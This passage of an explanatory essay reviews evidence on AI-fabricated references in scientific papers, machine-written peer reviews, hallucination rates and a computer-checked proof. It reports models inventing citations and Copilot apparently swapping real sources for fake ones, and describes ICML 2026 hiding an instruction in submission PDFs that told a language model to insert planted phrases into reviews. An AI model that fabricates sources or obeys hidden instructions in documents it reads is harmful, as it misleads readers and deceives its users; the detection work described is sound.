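*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, reports that even the best AI tools produce some false information, but that the rate varies greatly by topic. It cites one test on scientific subjects with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were made up. So Galactica's failures can't show that language models will always be useless for science.

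Some of the failures came from Meta's choices, such as letting the model write citations from memory. Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but she gave no figure.

Marketing is probably the best explanation for why Galactica lasted three days while ChatGPT, with the same weakness, became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Both carried warnings, so warnings can't explain the difference. Pineau called Galactica's release "low-key", but its website announced a mission to "organize science", and LeCun promised whole papers with relevant references. That promise gave specialists a reason to check the references. ChatGPT also had extra training and an owner that people distrusted less, and a single pair of launches can't show how much each factor mattered.

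## Fabricated references and machine-written reviews since 2022

Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, researchers could test Black's predictions on the scientific literature. They have mostly tested his prediction about false citations, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. There is less evidence on his other predictions.

### Invented references in conference papers

Reference lists contained mistakes long before language models. Authors misspell names or copy the wrong page numbers, but a reader can usually still find the work, whereas a fabricated reference points to a work that doesn't exist. Language models make both kinds of error. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among the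 citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume number.

An audit that counts ordinary citation errors as fabrications will exaggerate the problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a search of the ACM's computing education literature in which software flagged suspicious references and people checked them. Most were ordinary errors or valid variants, but 30 were invented, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the invented references came from a single 2026 conference, SIGCSE TS, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

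Rates at larger conferences are similar. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, again with a manual check. Nearly 300 (about 1.7%) contained invented references. Half of those were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, where the rate was about 3.6%.

The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes the 100 invented citations that GPTZero found in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each of those 53 papers. GPTZero profits from finding such cases, but it published the citations in full, so anyone can check them.

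### How common they are across science

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their software looked up each cited title in two large databases, removed references to non-academic sources and searched Google Scholar for whatever was left. Some titles still had no match, as had always been the case. The team therefore treated the failure rate from before ChatGPT as background and attributed the increase to language models:

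invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of published biomedical papers). If the trends held until December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

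Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like carelessness than the deliberate cheating that Black emphasized in his second thread.

A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in The Lancet, looked for individual fabricated references in 2,471,758 PubMed Central papers. Topaz explained the results to 林 (2026) in a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. In one cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Topaz began the project after an editor spotted a fabricated reference in a draft Topaz had written and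 checked several times.

Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of the level differ widely. Topaz's papers averaged about 51 references each, so 56.9 per 10,000 papers is roughly 0.011% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is about 24 times higher. Topaz's team had to filter strictly to avoid false alarms and probably discarded some genuine cases. Zhao's method counts anything that has made titles harder to match since 2022, whether or not a language model was responsible. Zhao and colleagues call their figure conservative, but this gap is a reason to doubt that.

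Neither audit proves that language models caused the rise. Topaz said so, and also pointed to paper mills and weak checks by journals. But Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Together with the timing, this makes language models the most likely main cause. The steepest part of the rise was just beginning in August 2024, when LeCun told Black that language models hadn't hurt publishing.

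### Credit for papers that nobody wrote

Black's prediction that real researchers would collect citations for papers they never wrote has come true. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor in chief of Disability Studies Quarterly wrote to the professor Sarah S. Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Richardson had seen such citations in her students' essays but was surprised to be the subject of one.

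The names in invented references are often invented too. Zhao and colleagues found them 22% less likely than the names in real references to match any existing author. Those that did match belonged to people who had published, on average, 69% more papers than the authors in comparable real citations. This fits how language models generate text, since well-known surnames appear more often in their training data.

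Black also expected other authors to cite the nonexistent papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications that other papers already cite. Some authors have presumably copied a reference without looking for the paper. But two authors who ask a language model similar questions can also get the same fake title independently, so a repeated citation doesn't prove copying.

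The audit may miss the most widely cited fabricated references, because it counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it.

Existing checks remove few of these references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Topaz found that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

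Journals do sometimes act on fabricated references. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain in July 2026. The commentary's authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the catalog numbers of real papers, into formatted references, and hadn't checked the output. Most of the dozen or more references don't appear in public databases. If their account is right, Copilot replaced real sources with fake ones during formatting.

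Experienced academics have also published work containing fake references. Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) that Taylor & Francis had retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals, who couldn't explain how several fake references had got into it.

These cases only partly support Black's prediction that generated text would be hard to detect. Reviewers and editors miss fabricated references, but software finds many of them by looking up titles. False claims are much harder to detect in a paragraph whose references are all real, and nobody has counted such claims on a similar scale.

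### Polished writing and weak research

Black's more general point was that fluent science writing is not science. The best evidence on this comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

After authors began using language models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to similar authors who hadn't. The largest increases, up to 89%, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. This supports Black's premise that language models make papers easier to produce. It also shows a benefit that he said little about outside his discussion of translation.

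The team then compared the complexity of the writing with the quality of the papers. They measured complexity with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance in papers with them. The team found the same pattern in 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, where they used reviewers' scores to measure quality.

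So busy readers can no longer treat sophisticated prose as weak evidence of careful work, which is close to what Black feared. The study doesn't show that the AI-assisted papers were false, or that using AI made the research worse. Weaker researchers may use AI more, and some reviewers may mark a paper down because it sounds machine-written. The Flesch score also rewards long words and sentences, which isn't what most people mean by good writing.

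The results depend on recognizing AI-assisted text, which is easier for groups of papers than for single ones. The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 5% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2% of a large batch, and *a* is the machine-written share, then

0.01(1 − *a*) + 0.05*a* = 0.02, so *a* = 25%

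One abstract containing the word is very weak evidence of AI use, because people use the word too. But the team had to classify individual abstracts to determine when each author first used AI, so some of those dates will be wrong. Prolific authors also have more chances to be flagged, and the team acknowledges in the paper that its adoption dates may depend on productivity.

The method can miss a good deal:

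- It reads only abstracts, so it overlooks an author who writes the abstract and has a machine write the related-work section.
- Heavy editing removes the telltale words.
- Later models may favor different words from GPT-3.5, and the data end before the more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) applied a similar method to 1.1 million papers, but only in groups. They estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer-science papers, and up to 9% in mathematics and the Nature journals. Generated text has therefore entered real papers, as Black predicted, though much of it may be harmless polishing.

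Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors who adopted language models cited more books, more recent papers and slightly less-cited work, which counts against the gloomier forecasts. However, co-author Mathijs de Vaan said the team had examined only citations it could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). In the later audit, by several of the same researchers, even the real citations in papers with invented references leaned toward prominent authors. Perhaps careful users are finding overlooked work while careless ones accept whatever famous names the model suggests.

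### Reviews at ICML 2026

Black's joke about fake reviews has come closest to reality at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. In 2026 it assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

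*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the trap the organizers then set. They put an instruction, invisible to human readers, in the PDF of every submission. It told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any particular pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being selected. A person checked every review that contained both of its paper's phrases. The organizers put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

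ICML caught 795 reviews written with AI by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. Of these people, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", who review in connection with a submission of their own, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed the AI-written reviews. The 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews lost their place in the reviewer pool.

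The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the rate among people who had promised not to use AI must be higher. Reviewers could also easily avoid the trap by editing the text or finding the hidden instruction, which was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and some models did not follow it. The organizers thought it might catch only the most careless reviewers, who uploaded the paper and pasted the answer.

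A review is fake when it presents an assessment that nobody made. A person can write one without any software by skimming the abstract and bluffing. A machine-written review can still present a real assessment, because a reviewer might read a paper closely, reach a judgment and have a language model turn rough notes into paragraphs. The judgment would be real even if using the model broke a promise. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

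Some of the 795 reviews were probably fake in this sense, since reviewers who left in two planted phrases may not have thought much about the rest. But ICML expressly made no judgment about the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions. Better evidence may come from the conference's own comparison of outcomes under the two policies, which used random assignment, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*.

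### Literature search with retrieval

Galactica generated references from its training, without looking them up. A system with retrieval uses the user's question to search for relevant documents and gives their text to the model, which bases its answer on them. The system can copy titles and authors from the database record, which greatly reduces the need for guesswork. It can also block most invented works by accepting only references that match a record.

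Several errors are still possible. The search may miss the most relevant paper, or the model may add a reference from memory when the search finds too little. The database may contain ghost entries like those accumulating in Google Scholar. Most importantly, the model can cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Their audit doesn't count it.

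Retrieval hadn't solved the problem by the end of the large audits' data. Invented references were still increasing in late 2025, although search had become a common feature of AI tools. Some authors were presumably using older tools or leaving search off. More recent evidence could look better, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The audits end too early to confirm or refute that.

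Tests of current models show that they still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and publishes a "hallucination rate". The definition is in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + unanswered)

The rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know.

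| Model | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Each rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% is a share of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

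The test doesn't ask for citations, so these figures aren't rates of invented references. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at a higher rate than its predecessor, which suggests that newer models don't automatically guess less. Two of Google's models rarely guess, which shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing.

### Public trust

Surveys don't yet support Black's largest claim, that unchecked cheating would make the public lose trust in science. In *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024), the Pew Research Center reported that 76% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That was down from 87% in April 2020, but the figure had already dropped to 77% by December 2021, almost a year before Galactica.

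These surveys don't isolate the effect of AI. The pandemic and party politics affected trust over the same years, and most people have probably never heard of a fabricated reference. Researchers could learn more by telling some randomly chosen people about such cases and comparing their trust in science with that of people who weren't told, though this would measure only the immediate reaction to bad news.

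Black's prediction that generated text will influence how people think is just as hard to assess, because the studies of references and reviews measure what scientists publish and don't measure what readers come to believe.

### A proof that a computer checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof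 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result.

People had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking software was sound. The software then checked the 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. A hallucinated step would have failed the check, however convincing it looked, so nobody had to trust Claude's fluency or Alpöge's reputation.

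This is a serious counterexample to the idea that machine-written science must be less reliable. It also fits Black's view that prose is poor evidence of science, because here the evidence was separate from the prose. Similar checks can help in other fields, where a journal can automatically confirm that every cited paper exists or rerun an author's code. But no program can tell from a manuscript alone whether a clinical trial took place or whether the researchers measured what they say they measured. For most research, readers still depend on an honest and careful written account.

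| Black's prediction | Main evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text will enter real papers | AI had modified up to 22% of computer-science content by September 2024 | Correct |
| It will be hard to detect | 85.3% of invented references in bioRxiv preprints survived to publication, but software can find many | Correct for human reviewers, less so for software |
| False citations will credit real authors and spread | Richardson's case; ghost entries in Google Scholar | Correct on credit; extent of spread unknown |
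| The text will influence how people think | No direct measurement | Untested |
| Reviews will be fake too | 795 ICML reviews broke a ban on AI | Machine-written reviews are real; the number of fake ones is unknown |
| Easy cheating will put public trust at risk | US confidence in scientists fell mostly before ChatGPT | No AI effect shown |
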